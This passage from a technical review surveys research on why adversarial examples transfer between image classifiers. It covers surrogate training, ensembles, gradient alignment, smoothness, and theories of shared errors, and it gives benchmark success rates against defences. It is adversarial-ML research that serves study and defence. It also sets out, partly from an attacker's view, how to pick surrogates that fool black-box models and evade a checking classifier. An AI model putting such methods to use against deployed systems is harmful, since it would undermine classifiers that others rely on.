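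The likely reason is that the attack climbs to a local maximum of the surrogate's loss that the target classifier does not share. Miller and Vosoughi (2020), in *Query-Free Adversarial Transfer via Undertrained Surrogates*, tried to avoid such maxima by stopping the surrogate's training early, before its loss surface became too complicated. They trained surrogates on CIFAR-10 for 90 epochs (passes through the training data), saved a copy after each epoch, and attacked the copies with changes of up to 0.05 (about 13/255) per pixel value.

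The table shows the accuracy of five target classifiers on images made with a ResNet18 surrogate. With momentum, each step keeps part of the previous steps' direction, which helps an attack escape local maxima.

| Attack | Fully trained surrogate | Best earlier copy |
|---|---|---|
| Iterated, without momentum | 22–35% | 2–6% |
| Iterated, with momentum | 16–27% | 2–6% |

Momentum helped with the fully trained surrogate but made almost no difference with the copy from earlier in training. This would be expected if the earlier copy had fewer local maxima to escape. On ImageNet, the gains from stopping training early were generally smaller, and for one surrogate, MobileNetV2, they mostly disappeared.

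Alignment alone could not account for these results. It rose sharply after epoch 30, when transfer also improved, but then often stayed high while transfer got worse. The curvature of the surrogate's loss was lower at the best epoch than at the end of training. Miller and Vosoughi fitted a regression that used alignment, its square, the surrogate's curvature and a constant for each surrogate architecture, and it explained 68% of the variation in the target classifiers' accuracy. Their reported significance levels are probably too optimistic, because copies of one network saved a few epochs apart are not independent observations.

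### Why the chosen wrong class rarely transfers

A targeted attack succeeds only if one chosen class scores higher than all the others, and a step weakly aligned with the target model's gradient gives the attacker little control over which class scores highest.

In Liu and colleagues' targeted experiments, an iterated attack made the surrogate output the chosen wrong class every time, but other networks gave that label to only 0% to 4% of the images. Increasing the size of the change from about 23 to 31 did not help, even though it moved the images further in the surrogate's direction.

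A single gradient step could rarely produce the attacker's chosen label, even on the network that supplied the gradient. In the plane around the anemone fish image, each network produced only 9 to 21 of the 1,000 possible labels, so nearly all the labels an attacker might choose were missing from that plane.

When an untargeted attack on VGG-16 fooled two of the five networks, they gave the same wrong label to 13% to 40% of the images, depending on the pair. Part of that agreement may reflect the texture of the perturbation, since "jigsaw puzzle" made up 7% to 15% of the wrong labels. An attacker can therefore cause networks to share a wrong label without being able to choose which label it is.

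Liu and colleagues improved transfer by attacking four networks at once and testing the images on a fifth. The first-order formula suggests one reason this works. If four surrogates have gradients of equal length, and each gradient has an alignment of 0.02 with the others and with the target classifier's gradient, then their average has an alignment of about 0.04 with the target's. Averaging keeps what the gradients have in common, while their individual components partly cancel. An iterated attack on all four is also less likely to exploit a local maximum that belongs to only one of them.

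With untargeted changes of size 17, smaller than those in the single-surrogate attacks, the fifth network classified at most 6% of the images correctly. Targeted changes of size 30 made it output the chosen wrong class on 11% to 46% of the images, depending on which network was left out.

Some of these images also fooled Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service whose model and training data Liu and colleagues did not know. They sent it 100 targeted images made with VGG-16 and 100 made with four networks. Clarifai returned labels unrelated to the true class for 57% of the VGG-16 images and 76% of the four-network images. Its labels were close to the chosen wrong class for 2% and 18%, respectively. The researchers judged the labels themselves and did not report how noise alone affected Clarifai's labels.

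### A bound and three quantities

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2019) derives the same first-order effect for the target classifier's loss, $L_f$, instead of its margin. If the loss is linear over the step, an L2 step of length $\epsilon$ along the surrogate's gradient raises it by at most $\epsilon\,\|\nabla_x L_f\|$, the increase that a white-box attack would achieve, because the alignment cannot exceed 1. The experiments had only two classes and used the negative of the classifier's signed score for the true class as the loss, so the bound applied directly to the margin.

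Demontis and colleagues used three quantities to explain transfer:

- $S$, the size of the target classifier's loss gradient, which limits how much any attack can achieve. For an L2 limit it is the gradient's L2 norm, and for an L-infinity limit it is the sum of the absolute values of its entries.
- $R$, the gradient alignment, which is the share of the white-box increase that the surrogate's step achieves.
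- $V$, the variance of the surrogate's loss at an image when the surrogate is retrained on different samples of data. This does not come from the bound. The idea is that an attack is less likely to transfer if the loss surface it climbs would look different after retraining.

They tested these on two small tasks, telling handwritten 8s from 9s and detecting Android malware. For the digits, they trained the surrogate and the target classifier on separate sets of 5,900 images. Of the six kinds of model they used, five served as both surrogates and targets. They trained each of these five with weak and with strong regularisation, a penalty that keeps the learned function simpler. The sixth, random forests, which combine many decision trees, served only as targets because they have no gradient for an attack to follow.

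$S$ predicted which of two versions of the same kind of model was more vulnerable. For a linear support vector machine (SVM), which separates the classes with a flat boundary, strong regularisation made the gradient smaller and reduced the error rate under a white-box attack of length 1 from 96% to 19%. But $S$ could not rank different kinds of model by vulnerability. Weakly regularised logistic regression had the largest gradients but was not the easiest to fool.

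$R$ was the best predictor across different pairs of models. Its correlation with the ratio of black-box to white-box error was 0.91 for digits, with changes of length 1, and 0.69 for malware, with up to five features added to each app. A researcher can compute $R$ without running an attack.

Attacks also transferred better from surrogates with a lower variance $V$ in these tests. The next table shows the average error rate of the target classifiers on digits altered by perturbations of length up to 2.

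| Kind of surrogate | Weak regularisation | Strong regularisation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 22% | 69% |
| Logistic regression | 31% | 51% |
| Ridge classifier | 21% | 43% |
| SVM with a curved boundary | 57% | 68% |
| Small neural network | 56% | 66% |

But regularisation also changed $R$. Two weakly regularised linear SVMs trained on separate images had an alignment of 0.14, compared with 0.88 for two strongly regularised ones. The score of a linear SVM is a linear function of the image, so an attack cannot get stuck at a local maximum. Better alignment must therefore explain most of the large improvement in the table's first row, and $V$ may have predicted the improvement mainly because unstable surrogates are also poorly aligned.

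These alignments are not directly comparable with the ImageNet figures, because random directions are less orthogonal in small images. For a digit with 784 pixels, the typical random cosine is 0.036, about 14 times that for the photograph. Multiplying an alignment by $\sqrt{n}$ gives its ratio to the typical random cosine. An alignment of 0.88 between digit classifiers is about 25 times the random level, and 0.02 between ImageNet networks is about 8 times.

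### Smoothness and a guaranteed minimum

Demontis and colleagues proved an upper bound on how much a transfer attack can achieve. Yang and colleagues (2021) proved a lower bound on the probability of transfer. The bound depends on how similar the models' gradients are and how smooth the models are. A model is smooth if its loss gradient changes little as the image changes. Yang and colleagues measured smoothness with a single constant that limits how fast the gradient can change anywhere.

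Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, adapted this bound by replacing the constant with the largest curvature at images from the data. They count an attack as transferring only if both models label the clean image correctly and both mislabel the altered one. For a fixed attack, the bound has the form

$$P(\text{transfer}) \geq C - k\sqrt{1 - S_{\min}},$$

where $S_{\min}$ is the lowest gradient alignment between the two models at any image from the data. (This is a different quantity from the gradient size $S$ above.) $C$ is larger when the surrogate is accurate and smooth and when the attack nearly always fools it.

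The bound shows the direction of each factor's effect, but it guarantees nothing when gradients are nearly orthogonal. $C$ is at most 1, because it is the guaranteed probability when the alignment is perfect. If the attack nearly always fools the surrogate and the target classifier is easy to push across its boundary, $k$ is about $\sqrt{2}$. With an alignment of 0.05, the guaranteed probability is then at most 1 − 1.38 = −0.38. It can be positive only if the alignment exceeds about 0.5 even at the least favourable image. In Liu and colleagues' study, most errors transferred between networks with alignments far below that, so the evidence for the two factors has to come from experiments.

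### Why slightly robust surrogates work better

Zhang and colleagues tried to explain why adversarial training against very small input changes makes a network a better surrogate, while training against larger changes makes it a worse one. On CIFAR-10 and on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, they found that as the changes used in training grew, smoothness improved quickly at first and then levelled off, while alignment with ordinary target classifiers kept falling. Transfer would therefore rise as long as the gain in smoothness outweighed the loss of alignment, and then fall.

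Adversarial training changes both factors at once, so it cannot separate their effects. Zhang and colleagues also tried methods that affect the two factors differently. Two of these penalise gradients during training, either of the loss or of the class scores, and both make the network much smoother. Another, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), looks for parameters that can shift slightly without raising the loss much, and it improves both alignment and smoothness. The table gives the success rate of untargeted attacks on a VGG-16 network using ResNet18 surrogates, all trained on CIFAR-10.

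| Training of the surrogate | Alignment with the target classifier | Limit 4/255 | Limit 8/255 | Limit 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.141 | 42.3% | 71.4% | 90.6% |
| Penalty on the loss gradient | 0.139 | 55.6% | 93.2% | 99.7% |
| Penalty on the score gradients | 0.185 | 65.8% | 91.3% | 98.3% |
| SAM | 0.196 | 64.3% | 94.1% | 99.7% |
| SAM and penalty on the score gradients | 0.219 | 70.1% | 96.6% | 99.9% |

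The first two rows come closest to isolating the effect of smoothness, because their surrogates have practically the same alignment. At 8/255, the smoother one succeeds 22 percentage points more often. It lags behind the better-aligned surrogates at 4/255 but catches up with them at 8/255.

Across all the surrogates, alignment mattered most for small changes to the input, and smoothness became more important for larger ones. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between alignment and attack success fell from 0.86–0.92 at 4/255 to 0.59–0.82 at 16/255, depending on the target classifier, while the correlation for smoothness rose from 0.42–0.61 to 0.70–0.77. The first-order formula and its curvature term predict this shift. On ImageNette the shift was weaker, and for some target classifiers the role of alignment hardly changed.

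Together the two factors explained between 69% and 92% of the variation in success. These figures depend partly on which surrogates Zhang and colleagues chose to train. Several were poorly aligned because of training methods such as blending pairs of images, and a wide spread in alignment makes a strong correlation easier to find. The success rates also include errors that noise of the same size would have caused, especially at 16/255.

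Better surrogates helped targeted attacks too. At 8/255, the success rate against the same VGG-16 network rose from 33% with an ordinarily trained surrogate to 78% with one trained using SAM and the penalty on score gradients. CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, so getting a network to predict a chosen class is much easier than with the 1,000 classes in Liu and colleagues' experiments.

Neither smoothness nor gradient alignment is enough to pick the best surrogate. SAM beat the loss-gradient penalty in 11 of 12 untargeted comparisons on CIFAR-10, even though its networks were less smooth, but lost in 11 of 12 on ImageNette. An attacker can measure smoothness on the surrogate alone, but measuring alignment with the target classifier requires the target's gradients, which a black-box attacker does not have. Zhang and colleagues instead measured how well surrogates trained in different ways aligned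 with one another, and favoured the methods whose gradients agreed best with the rest.

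## Why separately trained classifiers make the same errors

Gradient alignment and smoothness help predict whether an attack will transfer, but they do not explain why two separately trained networks should have aligned gradients. Researchers have proposed four explanations. Accurate models may place their decision boundaries in nearly the same positions. They may learn the same predictive patterns, including some that people do not use. The geometry of the data may make every accurate classifier vulnerable to the same changes. Finally, networks may pack many features into few dimensions in similar ways.

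All four explanations could be partly true. They have different implications for how an auxiliary model must differ from the target classifier before the two stop sharing errors, which matters to an attacker choosing a surrogate or a class check.

### Boundaries that nearly coincide

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured how far apart the decision boundaries of two models lie. They moved from a test image in a straight line until the label assigned by the first model changed, and recorded the distance. They then did the same for the second model along the same line. The difference between the two distances is the gap between the boundaries in that direction. The lines ran towards an adversarial example, the nearest test image of another class, or a random image with another label.

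One study compared logistic regression, a support vector machine and a fully connected neural network on MNIST. For most pairs, the gap between the two classifiers' decision boundaries was smaller than the distance from the image to the boundary of the surrogate (the attacker's own model), in every type of direction measured. Between two neural networks, an image had to move an average L2 distance of 1.64 along the adversarial direction to cross the surrogate's boundary, while the gap was 0.32. The gap grew to 0.63 when the target classifier had undergone adversarial training. An attack that slightly overshoots the surrogate's boundary will therefore usually cross the target's boundary too.

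To fool $f$ and still pass the class check by $h$, an image must lie beyond the boundary of $f$ but not beyond that of $h$. If the two boundaries are 0.32 apart along the line of attack, the attacker has little room to stop between them, and none if the boundary of $h$ comes first.

Tramèr and colleagues also estimated how many different directions lead to shared errors. At most $1/\alpha^2$ mutually perpendicular directions can each have a cosine of $\alpha$ or more with the gradient, because their squared cosines cannot add up to more than 1. A cosine of 0.2, for example, allows 25 directions. For each image, they built the largest such set and tested a change of length 5 along every direction, then tested random mixtures of the directions that worked.

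| Pair of MNIST networks | Directions that fooled the surrogate | Directions that also fooled the other network | Random mixtures that fooled the surrogate | Random mixtures that fooled the other network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 44.3 | 24.9 | 99% | 89% |
| Convolutional | 15.2 | 2.2 | 80% | 63% |

About 25 perpendicular directions work against the fully connected network, so a surrogate does not have to identify one exact direction. The shared space is much smaller for convolutional networks, which are closer to the image classifiers in general use. A change of length 5 can also turn some digits into others.

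The closeness may have a simple cause. In a task of distinguishing 3s from 7s, Tramèr and colleagues shifted every image a distance of 4 along the line between the average 3 and the average 7. Computing this shift requires the training images but no surrogate model.

| Model | Accuracy on clean digits | Accuracy on shifted digits |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
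| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

The researchers judged the correct labels self-evident, although some images had a faint "ghost" of the other digit. The shift works because an accurate model has to respond to the difference between the class averages. Every linear or quadratic model they found that did not respond to it had low accuracy. They also proved that the shift fools a more complex model on some images if the model's internal features roughly preserve the shift's direction. The convolutional network did not meet this condition and was the most resistant to the shift.

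On this view, an auxiliary model with a completely different design will still share errors with the target classifier if both are accurate on the same task. Chen and Liu object in *A Theory of Transfer-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) that adversarial examples also transfer from inaccurate surrogates, whose boundaries cannot closely match those of an accurate classifier. Li, Guo and Chen, for example, produced such examples with auto-encoders that were trained on 20 images and were poor classifiers. The boundaries could still be close along the few lines that an attack follows, but that is almost the definition of transfer, so it explains little.

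### Two accurate models whose errors do not transfer

Tramèr and colleagues also built a dataset on which transfer fails. On ordinary images of 3s and 7s, more than 60% of adversarial examples with perturbations of length 4 transferred between a linear and a quadratic model. They then allowed negative pixel values and altered two pixels, $p$ and $q$, at the centre of every image so that the two had opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7.

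The product $pq$ therefore identifies the digit perfectly. A quadratic model can compute this product, but no weighted sum of $p$ and $q$ separates the two classes, so the linear model ignores them and relies on the strokes of the digit. An ordinary gradient attack easily fooled the linear model, and changing whether the two pixels had the same sign easily fooled the quadratic one, but neither change transferred to the other model.

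This shows that two accurate but fragile models need not share their adversarial errors. Each model would also be an excellent class check for an attack on the other, because it would still recognise the altered digits. An attacker could still fool both by combining the two changes. Tramèr and colleagues left open whether any natural dataset has this property.

### Predictive patterns that people do not use

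The altered digits suggest that models share errors when they rely on the same patterns. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues developed this idea in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), arguing that networks learn patterns that predict the class but that a small change can reverse.

Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, restate the definitions for two classes, $y = 1$ and $y = -1$. A feature $\phi$ is a number that the network computes from the image. It is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the class:

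$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,y\,\phi(x)\,] \geq \rho > 0.$$

It is robust if this remains true under the worst change within the limit:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\| \leq \epsilon} y\,\phi(x+\delta)\Big] \geq \gamma > 0.$$

A non-robust feature is useful but not robust.

In an invented example, images have 10,000 pixel values, and a fixed pattern assigns a plus or minus sign to each pixel. Images of class 1 contain this pattern at a strength of 0.01, and images of class −1 contain its reverse, under random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. The pattern is too faint for a person to see, but a network can detect it by multiplying every pixel by its sign and taking the average. The result is about 0.01 for one class and −0.01 for the other, with a standard deviation of 0.001, so its sign practically always gives the right class. Changing every pixel of a class 1 image by 0.02 against the pattern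 moves the average from about 0.01 to about −0.01 and reverses the answer. Two networks trained on separate halves of these images would both learn the pattern, so the same change would fool both.

To test whether real networks learn such features, Ilyas and colleagues relabelled a training set. For each image, they picked a new label at random, made a small adversarial change so that an existing network gave the image that label, and saved the altered image with the new label. A photograph of a cat might now be labelled "dog", and to people the labels look random. They then trained a new network on the altered set.

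If adversarial changes exploited only quirks of the first network, the new network would learn nothing about real dogs. Springer and colleagues repeated the procedure and tested the new networks on ordinary, correctly labelled images.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 (chance 10%) | Nine broad ImageNet classes (chance 11%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images and labels | 94.1% | 94.8% |
| Altered images, random new labels | 46.8% | 49.2% |
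| Altered images, each class always given the same wrong label | 21.9% | 38.3% |

The last row addresses an objection known as robust feature leakage, which is that the adversarial change may slightly strengthen visible features of the new class, and a network could learn from those. When every cat image is labelled "dog", the visible features consistently indicate the wrong class, so learning from them should push accuracy on ordinary images below chance. Accuracy stayed above chance, so leakage cannot account for the whole effect, though the drop from the second row is a reason for caution about the effect's size.

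According to Springer and colleagues, Ilyas and colleagues also showed that changes aimed at non-robust features transfer between models. This account predicts that a surrogate helps if it has learned the same fragile patterns as the target classifier, even if their designs differ. It does not predict which of the many patterns a given network will learn.

### Fragile parts of visible things

A non-robust feature could be an artefact of the dataset, unrelated to anything people see, or a small part of a visible feature, such as the texture of a dog's nose. Springer and colleagues tested for the second possibility with images that contained only robust information about their class. For each original photograph, they altered an unrelated test image until the last hidden layer of an adversarially trained network responded to it as it had to the photograph.

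They gave these images to the networks trained on randomly relabelled data, which should have learned only non-robust features. These networks scored 21% to 23% on CIFAR-10 and 24% to 31% on the nine ImageNet classes. In a stricter test, networks that had learned consistently wrong labels scored 11% to 14% on CIFAR-10 and 22% to 24% on ImageNet. Some fragile patterns therefore seem to be parts of visible ones, although the stricter CIFAR-10 result is barely above chance.

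Networks appear to share robust features more widely than fragile ones. For example, two networks may both recognise a dog's shape but rely on different details of its texture. In one experiment, an ordinary ResNet50 correctly labelled 58% of images rebuilt from the features of another ordinary ResNet50, and 80% of images rebuilt from the features of a slightly robust one.

A slightly robust network should then be a better surrogate. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, tested this with targeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, with changes of up to 16/255. Two of the target classifiers, ViT and CLIP, differed greatly from the ResNet50 surrogates. ViT is a transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, and CLIP learns to match images with written descriptions. The table shows how often each target classifier gave the wrong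 class that the attack aimed for. The column headings give the L2 size of the changes used in the surrogate's adversarial training.

| Target classifier | Ordinary surrogate | Surrogate trained against 0.1 | Surrogate trained against 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| ViT | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

General errors cannot explain these figures, because an attack counted as successful only if the target classifier gave one specific label out of 1,000. Springer and colleagues suggest that the ordinary ResNet50 and the transformers rely on largely different features. Making the surrogate slightly robust moves it towards features that all these models use, but too much robustness makes it ignore fragile patterns that the ordinary target classifiers depend on, so the success rate falls again.

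Smoothness could also explain the results in the table. Zhang, Hu and colleagues found that light adversarial training also makes classifiers smoother, and that smoothness by itself helps adversarial examples transfer. Springer and colleagues did not separate this effect from that of shared features, so the table is weaker evidence for shared features than it first appears.

If the feature account is right, a class check should use a model that does not rely on the target classifier's fragile patterns. Springer and colleagues found that targeted examples made on ordinary networks did not transfer to adversarially trained ones, even though the changes were larger than those used in the adversarial training. This is promising, but an adversarially trained checker may still give such an image a wrong label other than the one the attacker chose. These checkers also tend to miss real changes of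 class.

### Changes that exist for every accurate classifier

A third account makes no assumption about what the networks have learned. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assume that a generator $g$ produces every image from a latent code $z$ of $d$ independent, normally distributed numbers. They also assume that $g$ is smooth, so a small change in the code makes only a small change in the image. In the simplest case, moving the code by a distance $t$ moves the image by at most $Lt$, where $L$ is a constant.

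Let $f$ and $h$ be two classifiers that disagree on at most a share $\delta$ of the images, and suppose that neither gives any one label to more than about half of them. Fawzi and colleagues prove that the share of images for which a single change of length $\eta$ or less alters both labels is at least

$$1 - \sqrt{\frac{\pi}{2}}\; e^{-(\eta/L)^2/2} - 2\delta.$$

If the classifiers disagree on 5% of images and $\eta = 2L$, this is 1 − 0.17 − 0.10 = 73%. A typical code has length about $\sqrt{d}$, so a change of $2L$ is small compared with the image when $d$ is large and the generator is smooth.

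The proof uses the fact that, in a normal distribution with many dimensions, if a region contains half of the probability, nearly all the rest lies close to it, whatever its shape. Expanding the region by a distance of 2 covers at least 97.7% of the total. Fawzi and colleagues apply this to the codes whose images neither classifier labels "3", a region that contains at least half of the probability. Most codes for images that both classifiers label "3" must lie near that region, so a small change to the code makes both classifiers choose another label.

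The theorem applies to models with different architectures and training, as long as they rarely disagree. However, it proves only that a shared change exists, not that an attack on $h$ would find a change that also fools $f$. For the digits with the two altered pixels, a combined change fooled both models, but neither model's own attack found it.

A more serious limitation here is that the theorem covers any change of label, right or wrong. The altered image in the proof is also an output of the generator, and it may really show a different class. Human judgement, treated as a classifier, would satisfy the same assumptions. Fawzi and colleagues accept this consequence and argue that if people's judgements are robust to small changes, a smooth generator with a high-dimensional code cannot be a correct model of natural images. The theorem therefore cannot be used to distinguish an error that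 two models share from a real change of class that both label correctly.

The theoretical limit is also far larger than the changes that fool real networks. In a companion result for single classifiers on SVHN, the theory guarantees that a quarter of images change label under a change of at most 36% of the typical image's length. For a ResNet-101, 1.4% was enough. On CIFAR-10, the theory gave 10%, compared with 0.02% for an ordinary Wide ResNet. Something other than this geometric limit must make real networks so much more fragile than the theory requires.

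### Leaving the surface on which natural images lie

Chen and Liu set out to explain why an inaccurate surrogate can work. They assume that natural images lie on a low-dimensional surface $M$ within the space of all possible images, and that a classifier learns both which parts of the surface belong to which class and the surface's approximate shape. For two classes, $A$ and $B$, the score is a product:

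$$s(x) = \frac{d(x,B) - d(x,A)}{d(x,B) + d(x,A)} \times \frac{r - d(x,M)}{r + d(x,M)},$$

where $d$ is the distance to a set. A positive score means class $A$. The first factor is positive when the image is closer to $A$ than to $B$. The second is positive within a distance $r$ of the surface and negative beyond it.

The surrogate learns its own versions of $A$ and $B$, which may be incomplete or even swapped, but by the theorem it has the same second factor as the target classifier. The attack's limit exceeds $r$, and the classes are so far apart that a change within the limit cannot reverse the sign of the first factor. A label can then change only if the image moves more than $r$ away from the surface, and a move that changes the surrogate's label also changes the target's. Therefore, every adversarial example made from an image in the part of the surface that the surrogate has learned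 transfers, even if the surrogate mislabeled the original image.

This would fit the 20-image surrogates, even the plain auto-encoder that had learned nothing about classes. An auto-encoder might learn something about the shape of the data from so few images, though nobody has shown that these surrogates did.

But the theorem assumes much of what it is meant to explain, because it has both models respond in the same way when an input leaves the surface. Chen and Liu prove that, with a different second factor, adversarial examples from a broad set of images do not transfer. When they approximate the classifiers with ordinary ReLU networks, their result guarantees only that the target classifier loses confidence, though the classifier may still give the correct label.

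Experiments also contradict a consequence of the formula. In a space of 150,528 dimensions, a random change points almost entirely away from a surface of, say, 1,000 dimensions. If the surface is nearly flat at that scale, random noise only slightly longer than $r$ should change every label, as an attack does. But in Liu and colleagues' experiments, noise caused far fewer errors than a step of the same size along another network's gradient. The direction of departure from the surface must therefore matter as well as the distance, and the theorem does not explain why networks would agree on that direction.

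### Features stored in overlapping directions

A network layer with 512 dimensions can hold at most 512 mutually perpendicular directions. If the network needs to represent more features than that, it can give them directions that overlap slightly. Interpretability researchers call this superposition. Its cost is interference, which means that activating one feature also activates others a little. If feature $i$ has strength $a_i$ and a direction $v_i$ of length 1, reading off feature $j$ gives

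$$a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i\,(v_i \cdot v_j).$$

In natural images, few features are active at once, so the sum stays small. An attacker can activate many features slightly, choosing the sign of each so that they all push the result in the same direction.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this with a synthetic task. Each input contains numbers that count as evidence for different classes. The true class is the one with the most total evidence, so a program can recompute it after any change to the input. The network must pass the evidence through a layer with fewer dimensions than there are classes.

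An invented example with four classes and two dimensions shows how this causes errors and when they transfer. Network P places classes 1 and 3 in opposite directions along one axis, and classes 2 and 4 in opposite directions along a perpendicular axis. Its score for each class is the evidence for that class minus the evidence for the opposite class. Network Q instead places class 1 opposite class 4, and class 2 opposite class 3.

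| Evidence for classes 1, 2, 3, 4 | True class | Scores of network P | Scores of network Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.5, 0, 0 | 1 | **0.6**, 0.5, −0.6, −0.5 | **0.6**, 0.5, −0.5, −0.6 |
| 0.6, 0.5, 0.2, 0 | 1 | 0.4, **0.5**, −0.4, −0.5 | **0.6**, 0.3, −0.3, −0.6 |

Adding 0.2 of evidence for class 3 makes P answer "2", although class 1 still has the most evidence and class 3 is unrelated to class 2. Q is unaffected, so it would check the class perfectly here. A third network with the same pairs as P would make the same error as P, even if all its directions were rotated, because rotation does not change how directions overlap.

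In experiments by Stevinson and colleagues, 1,000 attempts at each size of change produced no adversarial examples when the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes. With a narrower layer, attacks succeeded, and whether they transferred depended on the data. The researchers varied which inputs tended to be active together and, for each kind of data, compared 45 pairs of networks that differed only in their random starting weights.

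| Inputs that are active together | Arrangement of features across networks | Transfer rate |
|---|---|---|
| None in particular | Varies freely | 5% |
| Fixed pairs | Partly the same | 33% |
| Neighbouring classes in a fixed cycle | Nearly identical | 98% |

Training arranges features that often occur together so that they interfere little with each other. Strong correlations in the data leave few suitable arrangements, so separate networks arrive at the same one. On this account, an auxiliary model shares the target classifier's errors if their training data have similar correlations, even if the two datasets have no images in common.

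The evidence from image classifiers is less direct. Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer before the final scores of vision transformers and measured whether the overlap between class directions predicted how an attack changed the scores of classes other than the source class and the chosen wrong class. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions but only 0.16 when it had ten, the number of classes. An attack can move in few directions in two dimensions, so a high correlation there is not very surprising. The networks with two-dimensional layers were also only 59% accurate. In networks without the narrow layer, strong weight decay, which penalises large weights, raised the correlation from 0.14 to 0.79.

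The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) cautions that Stevinson and colleagues' formula for the best attack does not by itself show that superposition causes the vulnerability. For a linear network, the formula is the gradient of the difference between two scores, which would be the best direction whether or not features overlapped. The close match they found between actual attacks and the formula (cosines of 0.92 to 0.97) is therefore weak evidence. The experiment without a narrow layer and the transfer rates are stronger evidence, but both come from the synthetic task. Stevinson and colleagues claim only that superposition is sufficient for adversarial errors, and that other causes may dominate elsewhere.

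Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. In small models that compressed 100 features into 20 dimensions, more superposition generally made the models more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced superposition. For ResNet18 networks, they had to rely on sparse autoencoders, which try to break a layer's activity into separate features. The autoencoders reconstructed the activity of robust networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. An iterated attack also raised the number of active features in the last stage from 126 to 351, but a single-step attack hardly changed it. They could not alter superposition directly in a real network to see whether its robustness changed.

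### Observations that would separate the explanations

Some of the observations needed to choose between these explanations already exist. They count against any explanation in which the data alone determine the errors, and favour those in which the outcome also depends on what each model learns from the data. The digits with two altered pixels show that adversarial examples do not always transfer between classifiers that are accurate and fragile. In the nearest case with natural data, Li, Bradshaw and Sharma found that adversarial examples did not transfer between generative and discriminative classifiers in either direction. Targeted attacks from an ordinary ResNet50 also almost always failed against CLIP.

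The results from the relabelled training sets are evidence against Chen and Liu's version of the geometric account. If an adversarial change only moved an image off the surface of natural images, a network trained on such changes should not learn to recognise real dogs. But the experiment does not show whether non-robust features or superposition is responsible. Gorton and Lewis argue that interference would produce the same result, because an attack that works through overlapping directions activates combinations of features that are useful on ordinary images.

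Changing the correlations in the data could show whether shared predictive patterns or the arrangement of features causes transfer. Two networks could learn the same classes from two sets of photographs, with each object looking the same in both sets but appearing alongside different objects. Transfer should remain high if shared predictive patterns cause it, since the patterns for each class have not changed, and should fall if the arrangement of features causes it. Stevinson and colleagues varied the correlations only in their synthetic task. Their image classifiers developed similar overlaps from different random starting weights, but those networks had all trained on the same photographs.

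Surrogates that have never learned classes would test the geometric account. The plain auto-encoder nearly provides this test, but Li, Guo and Chen did not add the changes computed with it to unrelated photographs as a control. If the changes work only on the photographs they were computed for, an attacker can find other models' errors using a model trained without labels, and neither close decision boundaries nor shared class features would easily explain that.

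To find out why slightly robust surrogates work, researchers could attack ViT and CLIP using surrogates that are equally smooth but have learned different features. Zhang, Hu and colleagues did part of this test by using gradient penalties to make networks smoother without adversarial training, but the target classifiers in their main comparisons were convolutional.

We need human labels to tell whether Fawzi and colleagues' theorem describes real changes of class or errors that classifiers share. Researchers could search a generator's latent codes for the smallest change that makes two accurate classifiers both change their labels, then ask people to label the new images. If people change their labels too, the classifiers were right and the theorem describes real changes of class. If people keep the original label, the two models share an error on images the generator can produce, and using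 either model to check an image's class would fail against an attack on the other.

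## How far adversarial examples transfer across architectures

Two classifiers can differ in design, training data, initial weights and how well they resist attacks. Researchers need access to both models to find out which of these differences stop adversarial examples from transferring. Four groups published such comparisons between December 2025 and September 2026.

### One surrogate or four

The broadest comparison is the February 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, who ran about a hundred published transfer attacks under the same rules. They used 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs and let each attack change every pixel value by up to 16/255, in 10 steps for untargeted attacks and 300 for targeted ones. They tested the resulting images on four convolutional networks, four transformers and five defended systems.

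Their plain ensemble attack follows Liu and colleagues in attacking several networks at once, with ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3 as surrogates. It fooled these four convolutional networks at least 99.4% of the time. Its success rate on the transformers was 32.2% for ViT, 52.6% for PiT, 65.3% for Swin and 67.5% for Visformer. It succeeded 20.6% of the time against DiffPure, a defence that adds noise to an image and then removes the noise with a diffusion model before a classifier labels the image.

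This attack's average success rate on the benchmark is 66.8%, but that average includes the four surrogates. The average is 52.2% over the nine systems the attack did not use.

The table compares the ensemble with attacks that use only ResNet-50.

| Attack | Surrogates | VGG-16 | ViT | Swin | Adversarially trained classifier | DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated, without momentum | ResNet-50 | 36.5% | 7.5% | 15.7% | 39.7% | 8.7% |
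| Iterated, with momentum | ResNet-50 | 57.9% | 14.5% | 28.1% | 40.6% | 13.3% |
| Iterated, with momentum | All four | 100% (a surrogate) | 32.2% | 65.3% | 43.4% | 20.6% |
| MEF | ResNet-50 | 95.3% | 68.4% | 88.3% | 47.6% | 44.3% |
| OPS | ResNet-50 | 98.8% | 90.6% | 96.3% | 60.9% | 88.9% |

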